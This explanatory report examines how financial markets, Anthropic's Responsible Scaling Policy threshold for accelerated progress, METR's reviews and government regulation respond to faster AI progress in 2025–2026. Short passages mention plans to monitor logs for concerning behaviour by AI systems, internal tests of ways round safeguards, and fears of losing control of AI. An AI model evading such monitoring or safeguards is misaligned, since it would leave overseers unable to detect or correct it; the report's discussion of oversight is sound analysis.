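Markets have reacted fastest to products. Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, on 12 January 2026, and released 11 plug-ins for particular kinds of work on 30 January. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell 18%, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*. Software companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, lost $830 billion in market value that week. The 3 February drop came four days, or two trading days, after the plug-ins and 22 days after Cowork.

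Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had described the plug-ins as a relatively minor update. They didn't come with a new model, so frontier capabilities were the same on the day of the fall as a week earlier. Investors had learned where Anthropic intended to sell its existing capabilities.

Two days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and financial companies' shares fell the same day, according to Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026). The release was also evidence about the rate of progress, because METR later found that the model's time horizon was far above the long-run trend. But investors couldn't have known that on the day of the release, since METR's tests take time. Both Semafor and Fortune linked the fall to the model's skill at financial analysis.

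By 24 February the reaction had reversed. Anthropic announced more Cowork tools, for human resources, investment banking and design, and a fund of software shares rose 2%, Bloomberg's *Tech Stocks Power Gains After AI-Fueled Selloff* reported. Investors may have already priced in such products, or decided that they had sold too much.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) is an event study of the same weeks. Over three days around 24 February, shares in companies that earn money from maintaining and modernising old software did 2.6 percentage points worse than the others in the sample. The standard error is 1.3 points, so the difference is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Trading in these shares roughly doubled, but so did trading in the comparison group, which makes the heavy trading poor evidence that AI news was responsible.

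An essay may also have moved share prices that month. It was written as a memo from June 2028, after AI had replaced office workers and consumer spending had collapsed. David Beckworth, the host of Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recalled that the stock market "allegedly" fell in response. The essay was fiction and contained no product announcement or test result. If it did move prices, investors were still working out the consequences of capabilities they already knew about, and measuring the lag from any one release would understate how long they took to respond.

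### DeepSeek and Nvidia

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, when American markets were closed for a holiday. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell about 17% on 27 January, the fifth trading day after the release. The S&P 500 fell about 1.5% that day, so even with a β of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −14%.

R1's ECI score was three points below the record, so it didn't advance the frontier. But it was surprising that a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips had come so close, which suggested that AI companies might need fewer of those chips. However, DeepSeek had already published the low training cost of V3, R1's base model, in late December. Its app also became the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store in the days before share prices fell. The lag could therefore be a month, a week or a day or two, depending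 on whether investors were reacting to V3's training cost, R1's release or the app's popularity.

Nvidia lost value after DeepSeek made progress cheaper, but in other cases a better model might raise Nvidia's share price because customers want to use it more. A study that averages Nvidia's returns over many releases could therefore find no effect even if investors reacted strongly to each one.

### Share prices around model releases

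*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) avoids this problem by using past prices to identify which companies gain when people use more AI. It measures AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service through which customers reach more than 400 language models. It then estimates each company's exposure from how closely its share price followed growth in that use over the previous 13 weeks. Retailers rank high on average and the chipmaker AMD is near the bottom, so the most exposed companies aren't simply technology companies.

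They then compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. From the release date to five trading days later, the most exposed companies' shares did 1.7% better. Adjusting for other known influences on share returns reduced the difference to 0.9%, which is significant only at the 10% level. The difference was smaller around 36 releases by other developers.

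The gap between the two groups began to open before the release, perhaps because news of the model leaked, and stopped growing about five days after it. The gap reached about 3.5% when measured from five days before the release to ten days after. So the market takes a week or two to respond.

Borri and colleagues found that the exposed companies also did better in weeks without a frontier release, by 0.34% a week. About 0.4 points of the 1.7% would therefore probably have occurred without a release. The rest is reasonable evidence that markets price news about capability. We can learn little from it about acceleration, because the comparison mixes models that beat the trend with models that only kept up with it.

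### Bond yields and the speed of progress

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing the rate of progress. It uses US Treasury bonds because their payments don't depend on any AI company's profits. If AI news moves the prices of these bonds, investors have probably changed their view of the whole economy.

One paper examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term bond yields, the annual return from holding a bond until it matures, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders see models early, but that explains only part of this lead. METR, for example, had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public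 did.

Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast when the first general AI system will appear. The median forecast moved to an earlier date around the time of 17 releases, which they treated as news of faster progress, and to a later date around the other 13. The table shows the probability of yield movements at least as large as those observed if the release dates were random within each year, adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

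| Releases | Within 15 trading days | Within 30 trading days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 30 | 4% | 13% |
| 17 with an earlier forecast | 0.7% | 4% |
| 13 with a later forecast | 98% | 74% |

Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether yields fell more when the forecast moved further forward, because a clear result in one group and none in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. For 20-year Treasury bonds, the correlation was strong within 15 trading days, at 0.59, but only 0.17 within 30. A second method, which makes weaker assumptions about release dates, also gives a clear result for the first group in the short window but not in the long one.

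A forecast date can also move for reasons other than speed. A model that is better than expected brings every later milestone closer, even if the rate of progress stays the same. Metaculus forecasters who react to such a model have learned how capable the model is, but Andrews and Farboodi would still count their revised dates as news of faster progress.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) gives a more serious reason for doubt. It extends an earlier version of the study to 47 models, 23 of them open-weight. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Björkegren found no meaningful difference in the response based on how good the model was, how close it was to the frontier or which way the Metaculus forecast moved. If investors were reacting to the speed of progress,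 the forecast should matter more than the licence. A sample this small could miss a real difference, but for now the two studies' findings conflict on this point.

### Should faster progress raise interest rates?

The direction of the movement is also a puzzle, because a well-known argument predicts the opposite. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone much richer or to kill everyone. People who expect to be rich next year have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savers, borrowers have to pay more. In a simple version of the theory,

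real interest rate = impatience + growth in consumption + yearly probability of extinction

If impatience is 1% and growth is 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If growth is 30%, Halperin's rough benchmark for transformative AI, the rate is 31%.

In March 2026 Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still historically normal. In their original essay, Chow and colleagues suggested that low long-term rates mean either that transformative AI is probably decades away or that markets are badly wrong.

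Investors may take rapid growth seriously even when interest rates are low. For example, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth about $41 today if growth stays normal, but 15 cents if ten normal years are followed by 20 years of 30% growth. Investors who give the second case a 10% chance would demand a yield of 3.35% instead of 3%. At 50%, they would demand 5.3%. A rate of 2.75% is therefore good evidence against investors thinking such growth is likely, but weak evidence against them giving it a 10% chance.

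If this theory is right, falling yields around releases mean investors came to expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the decline would total 1.5 or 2.9 points. It is hard to believe that investors who were watching AI improve lowered their expectations that much.

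Under other theories, yields can fall on good news about AI. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi looked for this effect in the price of insurance against a US default and found no strong pattern. Another possibility is that AI enriches shareholders, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income and therefore save more.

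The economist Caleb Maresca has built models in which expectations of AI raise interest rates and others in which they lower them. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that wealthier households will control more of the AI that replaces workers. Households then compete to build up wealth beforehand, and interest rates rise well before the technology arrives. In a later model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brings new goods that people will want to buy, for example, they still have a reason to save.

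The ten-year Treasury yield rose from 4.03% on 24 February 2026 to a peak above 5.30% in October, then fell to 4.86% on 6 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI stocks halt worldwide sell-off as Wall Street trims its loss* (2026). This may not be the rise that Chow and colleagues predict, because these yields include expected inflation, which worried investors that autumn, and the war with Iran had raised oil prices. AI companies were also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which raises interest rates whether or not the investment pays off.

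### The day METR published its report

METR's report of 5 November 2026 was almost ideal for an event study of how markets respond to the rate of AI progress, because its news of faster progress at Anthropic did not come with a product or a new public model.

The S&P 500 fell 4.4% that day, its worst fall since April 2025, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/5/2026* (2026), but the midterm elections two days earlier are a much better explanation than METR's report. Journalists attributed the fall to the elections because Democrats made large gains, which led investors to fear limits on new data centres. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity that companies were expected to add in the United States in 2028, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI investment fears drive global stock sell-off*.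 CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* noted that Nvidia had already fallen 3.2% the day before METR's report.

Subtracting the market's movement doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the assumed β. Nvidia fell 9.3% on 5 November. With a β of 2, the market's fall predicts a drop of 8.8%, leaving an abnormal return of −0.5%, but with a β of 1.5, the abnormal return is −2.7%. Subtracting the market also removes some of the effect being measured, because Nvidia is a large part of the index. Its later returns don't resolve this, because news about its chief executive, who resigned a week later, also moved the price.

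The result also depends heavily on the period measured. The S&P 500 was down 4.4% after one day but only 1.3% by 12 November (calculated from the closing figures in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/12/2026*, 2026). Measured from the Friday before the elections, it was up 0.2%.

Anthropic's value would be the most direct test, but its shares weren't trading yet. That week, three prospective investors told the Wall Street Journal that the $1.5 trillion valuation under discussion would have to come down. If METR's finding made the company more attractive to them, other factors outweighed that.

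### What it would mean if prices didn't move

Markets may respond weakly to news because investors already expected it. Suppose a company is worth 10% more if AI progress has doubled in speed. If investors already thought this 80% likely, confirmation raises the price by only 1.9%, compared with 7.8% if they thought it 20% likely.

There is some evidence that markets anticipate new models. Share and bond prices start to move before release, and companies have already invested as if they expected rapid progress. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend about double that in 2026. By its calculations, these companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match.

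Investors may also believe that AI is improving faster but doubt that the companies they can invest in will profit from it. Competition could pass most of the gains to customers, as the DeepSeek case suggested. Financial news does move these shares. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose 24.7% on 11 November after reporting a smaller loss than analysts expected and raising its revenue forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI stocks rebound, and Wall Street nearly returns to where it was* (2026). If doubt about profits is the reason, companies that use AI should gain more from faster progress than companies that sell it. The high exposure of retailers fits this, though retail is only one industry.

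Some tests are too weak to detect a market response. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia around AI model releases, even those that forecasters saw as signs of faster progress. But they measured Nvidia over 30 trading days on either side of each release. If its price typically moves 3% a day, its average return over that window, across 17 releases, has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so an average gain of 10% could go undetected.

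The remaining possibility is that investors don't believe reports of faster progress. In that case, they will be surprised when the better models and the revenue arrive, and prices should move then. If investors had already priced in the faster progress, its arrival should change prices little. The steady gains of AI-exposed companies between releases look like a series of such surprises, but they could also be the extra return that investors demand for holding risky shares.

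## When does faster progress trigger AI companies' own safety rules?

Anthropic's safety rules include a threshold for how fast AI is improving. On 10 November 2026, the company stated in its share offering documents that it had met this threshold. METR had published its estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up five days earlier, and it dates the speed-up to 13 months before Anthropic's statement. Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to more monitoring, security work and disclosure, but not to a pause.

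### What counts as double speed

The threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. It can also meet the threshold through faster progress, if three conditions hold: Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate, automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

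Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Making two years of that progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). On the AECI, where progress adds points instead of multiplying, doubling the rate means gaining twice as many points a year. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count, because it may speed up progress by much less.

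To trigger Anthropic's rule, the company's rate of progress has to reach double each of two baselines. The first is the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to AI research. The second is the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such contributions.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have safety rules that depend on the speed of AI progress. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, AI self-improvement reached its highest level if there was either a superhuman AI research scientist or a sustained fivefold speedup, meaning that for several months a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI labelled the research scientist a leading indicator and the speedup a lagging one. If either condition was met, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified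 adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had a threshold for models that had substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates.

If normal progress is 15 points a year, Anthropic's threshold is 30 points a year and OpenAI's is 75. The speed-up METR measured at Anthropic is close to Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's. Anthropic can also act on a forecast, while OpenAI's rule required the faster pace to last for months. OpenAI's rule had the stronger consequence but would have taken effect much later.

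### From the February report to the November filing

Anthropic's risk reports state whether the company thinks it has crossed its thresholds. In the first one, from February 2026, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR replied that the report's evidence didn't support this conclusion. METR criticised the weak staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and said the argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It also recommended that Anthropic report measures that would give earlier warning.

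Anthropic published its second report on 14 August. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests had saturated by then, and it still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

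Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator from the numbers in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", which could also describe a speed-up of 1.2.

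METR published this criticism on 5 November, together with its main assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they hadn't. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, who had read METR's main assessment of progress up to October, thought that Anthropic had now crossed the threshold.

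Zinner also compared three versions of Anthropic's share-offering documents. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

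A day earlier, Anthropic had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the card covers one model, while the filing covers the trend and future models.

| Starting point | Date | Time until 10 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress speeds up, by METR's estimate | October 2025 | 13 months |
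| Anthropic publishes its first estimates of the speed-up | April 2026 | 7 months |
| METR thinks Anthropic may already have met the threshold | 15 July 2026 | 118 days |
| Anthropic puts the speed-up below two in its August report | 14 August 2026 | 88 days |
| METR publishes its assessment | 5 November 2026 | 5 days |

The five days understate how long Anthropic took to respond. Anthropic had redacted METR's findings, so it saw them before publication, and it had warned investors three days earlier. The seven months since April are a better measure of the delay. In April, Anthropic published estimates of 1.86 and 4.28, one below the threshold and one above it. Some delay was reasonable, because the threshold requires AI to be a plausible cause, and Anthropic attributed the gains it could explain to human research.

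If Anthropic crossed the threshold in July, as METR suspects, almost four months passed before it announced this. At 29 AECI points a year, its models would have improved by about nine points in that time, which would have taken more than seven months at the old rate. Two of the unreleased models METR found, Models 3 and 4, finished training during this period.

### What changed in practice

Once progress reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for concerning behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, and internal tests that find more ways round its safeguards than outside bug hunters do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in Anthropic's published safety roadmap. Some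 of this work started long before November. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had launched the security projects.

The immediate changes were small. On 5 November, in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis and new safety measures in the coming weeks. Anthropic wrote in the 10 November filing that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

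Anthropic was considering changing its safety policy to keep humans in charge of developing its most advanced models, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). The company didn't expect that Claude could safely design and build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight.

A threshold like this would once have had a stronger effect. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic's policy until February 2026 was to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, there is strong evidence that all competitors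 with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risks, and Anthropic cannot yet do so itself. Neither situation is likely to arise soon, because several companies are close together at the frontier and there is disagreement over how safe their models are. Anthropic can still choose to pause in other cases.

Basing the decision on future models also makes it unclear whether outside review is required. When Anthropic publishes a heavily redacted risk report on a "highly capable" model, an outside reviewer has to examine a nearly complete version of the report. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated research threshold. Since Anthropic's decision was based on models it expects to build, one could argue that the requirement doesn't apply yet. METR conducted its 2026 reviews anyway, by agreement with Anthropic.

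### The call to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of 12 September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). He was worried about misuse, economic disruption and losing control of AI, and thought that progress would still seem fast after a slowdown. Two months after the essay, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold.

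The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, and President Donald Trump disagreed with it.

The clearest action to follow was Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They will have more access than METR had for a short review, published on 20 October, of another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they agreed to do that review before Anthropic announced the new arrangement.

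Anthropic hasn't committed to slowing down alone. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reads the October filing as a promise to host the evaluators, and to do everything else only if the rest of the industry takes part. Public support from three competitors evidently didn't meet that condition.

Anthropic's other decisions don't look like a slowdown. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The next day it disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion falls due by the end of September 2027. It also told investors that the computing power it uses to run Claude internally is "continuously accelerating our pace of development", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

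METR's investigation ended on 29 October, 47 days after Amodei's essay, and test scores couldn't have revealed a slowdown that soon. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained 3.7 points in that time. At half that speed, they would have gained 1.9. That difference is within the normal scatter of a single model. Models released that autumn were also largely the result of earlier work.

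### Is it 1.9 or 2?

Current measurements can't reliably distinguish Anthropic's threshold of two from nearby values. If the true value is equally likely to be above or below METR's main estimate of 1.9, METR's 95% range implies roughly a 40% chance that it is above two. That range is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in models' scores. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

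Waiting for more data wouldn't do much to distinguish a speed-up of 1.9 times from a speed-up of two. With a baseline of 15 points a year, the first gives 28.5 points after a full year and the second gives 30, a difference of only 1.5 points.

The answer therefore depends on how sure Anthropic has to be, and its policy doesn't specify a probability. METR's estimate would be enough for a company that acts on at least a one-in-four chance of having reached a factor of two, but not for one that waits for 95% confidence. Counting expected acceleration helps Anthropic act earlier, but forecasting next year's speed is at least as uncertain as measuring this year's. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR also had to leave out Anthropic's forecasts, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

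Anthropic mentions that the policy could be improved by adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and have milder consequences. For example, a speed-up of 1.5 times could trigger an outside review. The choice between 1.9 and 2 would then matter less, because some safeguards would already be in place.

### A baseline that moves

The result depends just as much on the baseline. Anthropic's recent rate of 29 points a year is 2.07 times a baseline of 14 but only 1.87 times a baseline of 15.5. The right baseline could be even higher if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow.

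Anthropic has changed the definition twice since February 2026. The first version referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. By METR's measure, the whole industry had arguably reached that speed already, since the time horizon has doubled more than twice as fast since 2024 as it has since 2019. Reasoning models could explain that speedup even if AI did not help with the research. In April, Anthropic clarified that the doubling referred to capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The July version addresses speedups that don't come from AI help by using the fastest extended progress without significant AI help as one of its baselines.

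But the July baseline can rise. In the August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, though it thought AI had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going. If the company decided that progress at 29 points a year had lasted for three generations of models without significant AI help, the threshold would rise to 58 points a year. Anthropic hasn't announced such a change. The threshold therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's judgement of what caused the earlier progress, which is the part of METR's evidence that outsiders can least examine.

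The July revision also excludes cases in which AI only prevents a slowdown. Suppose progress by human researchers alone would fall from 15 points a year to 7.5 because new ideas are harder to find, and AI brings it back up to 15. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the threshold isn't met because capabilities are improving no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect acceleration that feeds on itself, and that a constant speed is weak evidence of that. The drawback is that a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without triggering the rule. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

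### A company judging itself

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, McCandlish, approve the risk reports and make the final decision on whether the safety assessment is good enough. Each report then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect board members. They must approve it only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models. Since April the trust has been able to request an outside review, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't done so for the August report.

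The same people run a company that was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of up to $1.02 trillion. This gives them a reason to play down the danger, but also a reason to advertise fast progress, because Anthropic told investors that Claude's help in building the next Claude strengthens its lead. It is therefore hard to say which way the conflict of interest would bias a particular estimate.

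Critics also object that Anthropic relaxed its rules before they could become costly. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin listed the end of Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop among the reasons for distrust. Amodei responded with examples of costly decisions, including the delay of Mythos. The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but it applied to the model's release, and the company could still use the model for its own research.

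Anthropic has serious arguments for relying on its own judgement. It sees new models and training data before anyone else, and fixed tests quickly become outdated. In 2024 it warned that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious. It also argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This last argument supports common rules for all companies better than letting each company decide when its own rules apply.

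If McCandlish is right that the redacted details would help competitors speed up, publishing them could increase the risk the threshold is supposed to control. Anthropic discloses where it has removed material from its risk reports and gives complete versions to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the complete version. Anthropic says it narrowed the group because some information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

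The risk of helping competitors is a good reason to withhold training methods but a weak reason to withhold a rounded estimate of the result. If Anthropic had written "roughly two" in August instead of "less than two", competitors would have learned nothing about how to copy its progress.

Outside review solves only part of the problem while the company controls what reviewers can publish. METR concluded that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing and that their conclusions didn't change. The full reviews that Anthropic's policy requires for highly capable models have stricter terms. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential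 information.

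## How quickly do governments and international bodies respond?

Governments have responded to individual AI models within days, mostly with advice. Binding laws have taken years, and neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 imposes a duty that begins when progress speeds up. In November 2026, the British prime minister and the UN Secretary-General called for international rules because of the pace of AI, and they hope for an agreement roughly a year later.

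### What triggers a legal duty

Most legal triggers are fixed quantities. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer then has to assess and reduce serious risks. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore receive notice before the model exists, but that notice depends on how much computing power the developer plans to use, not on how fast AI is improving.

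A fixed compute threshold covers fewer models of a given ability as training methods improve. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress. A model that needed 10²⁵ operations to train when the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would need about 10²⁴ two years later. If progress were twice as fast, with efficiency rising ninefold each year, it would need about 10²³. The Commission can adjust the threshold without a new law, but someone first has to notice that it is out of date.

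California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that. If Anthropic's count includes all stages of training, some of the year's best models fell below California's threshold. SB 53 still applies to a company that has trained one model above the threshold, but its requirements for each new frontier model don't cover the company's smaller models. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year.

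The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to using the rate of progress. Companies can sign it to show they comply with the AI Act. It asks them to divide serious risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

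A company almost has to assume a rate of progress to make such an estimate. If its models start to improve twice as fast, the time left until the next tier should roughly halve. Under the code, a regulator could therefore learn of a change in speed before the resulting models exist. However, the company doesn't have to slow down if the date moves earlier, and outsiders may never see the new date, because companies have to publish a summary at most.

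SB 53 requires developers to provide reports, but not forecasts. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

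SB 53 also covers models that the public hasn't seen. Large developers have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the law doesn't require the scores and training dates that the state would need to calculate a rate of progress.

A legal rule based on speed might look like Anthropic's own threshold for doubled progress, with a regulator judging whether it has been met. Sarma and colleagues suggest two simpler triggers for governments to reassess their plans: AI that can complete several-week software projects by itself, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Reaching either level is easier to establish than a change in the speed of progress, but the warning comes later.

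### From proposal to law

The table compares four official responses. The last column estimates how many times the length of tasks AI can do would double between the first official step and the date in the previous column or, for the G20 agreement, the planned adoption date. The estimates use METR's doubling times of 196 days for the AI Act and 131 days for SB 53 and the Digital Omnibus, the EU law that postponed parts of the AI Act. The G20 figure uses a doubling time of 4.7 months, estimated by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

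| Response | Signal | First official step | Adoption | Entry into force | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | No single event | April 2021, Commission's proposal | June 2024 | August 2024 | 6 |
| California's SB 53 | No single event | February 2024, an earlier bill, SB 1047 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 5 |
| EU Digital Omnibus | Late standards and delays in setting up national authorities | November 2025, Commission's proposal | June 2026 | July 2026 | 2 |
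| UK plan for a G20 agreement | AISI's estimate of faster progress, February 2026 | May 2026, AISI publishes the estimate | Planned for November 2027 | No date | 4 |

These figures measure how much AI changed while lawmakers worked, but they don't show whether a law was out of date when it was adopted. That depends on the kind of rule. A duty to report incidents within 24 hours works as well for a model with a ten-hour time horizon as for one with a one-hour horizon, but the level of capability that a compute threshold corresponds to changes over time.

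Long negotiations also gave lawmakers time to react to new developments. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out during the negotiations, in November 2022, and the final text included such rules. They have applied since August 2025, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

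The EU was much quicker to postpone parts of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The Omnibus entered into force 250 days later, six days before the main rules for high-risk AI systems would have started to apply. The rules for uses such as hiring, credit and education now start in December 2027, 16 months late, and those for AI in products such as medical devices start in August 2028, a year late. At the rate METR estimates for the period since 2023, time horizons would double between three and four times in 16 months.

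The delay may have permanent effects. The rules don't apply to systems that companies put on the market before the new dates, unless they later change the design significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gives the example of hiring software, which could stay outside the rules indefinitely if a company sells it before December 2027 (Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that this encourages companies to launch their riskiest systems early.

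Raposo (2026) criticises the Omnibus from the other side in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU only bought itself time. Both criticisms could be right, because a delay leaves a badly designed rule unchanged while allowing more systems to escape it.

Governments act much faster when they don't need to pass a law. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Eight days later, British ministers wrote to business leaders about AI-enabled cyberattacks (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, in *AI cyber threats*). techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) adds that AISI had found Mythos to be substantially better at offensive hacking than any model it had tested before. The ministers were reacting to one model's capabilities, so they didn't have to establish a trend.

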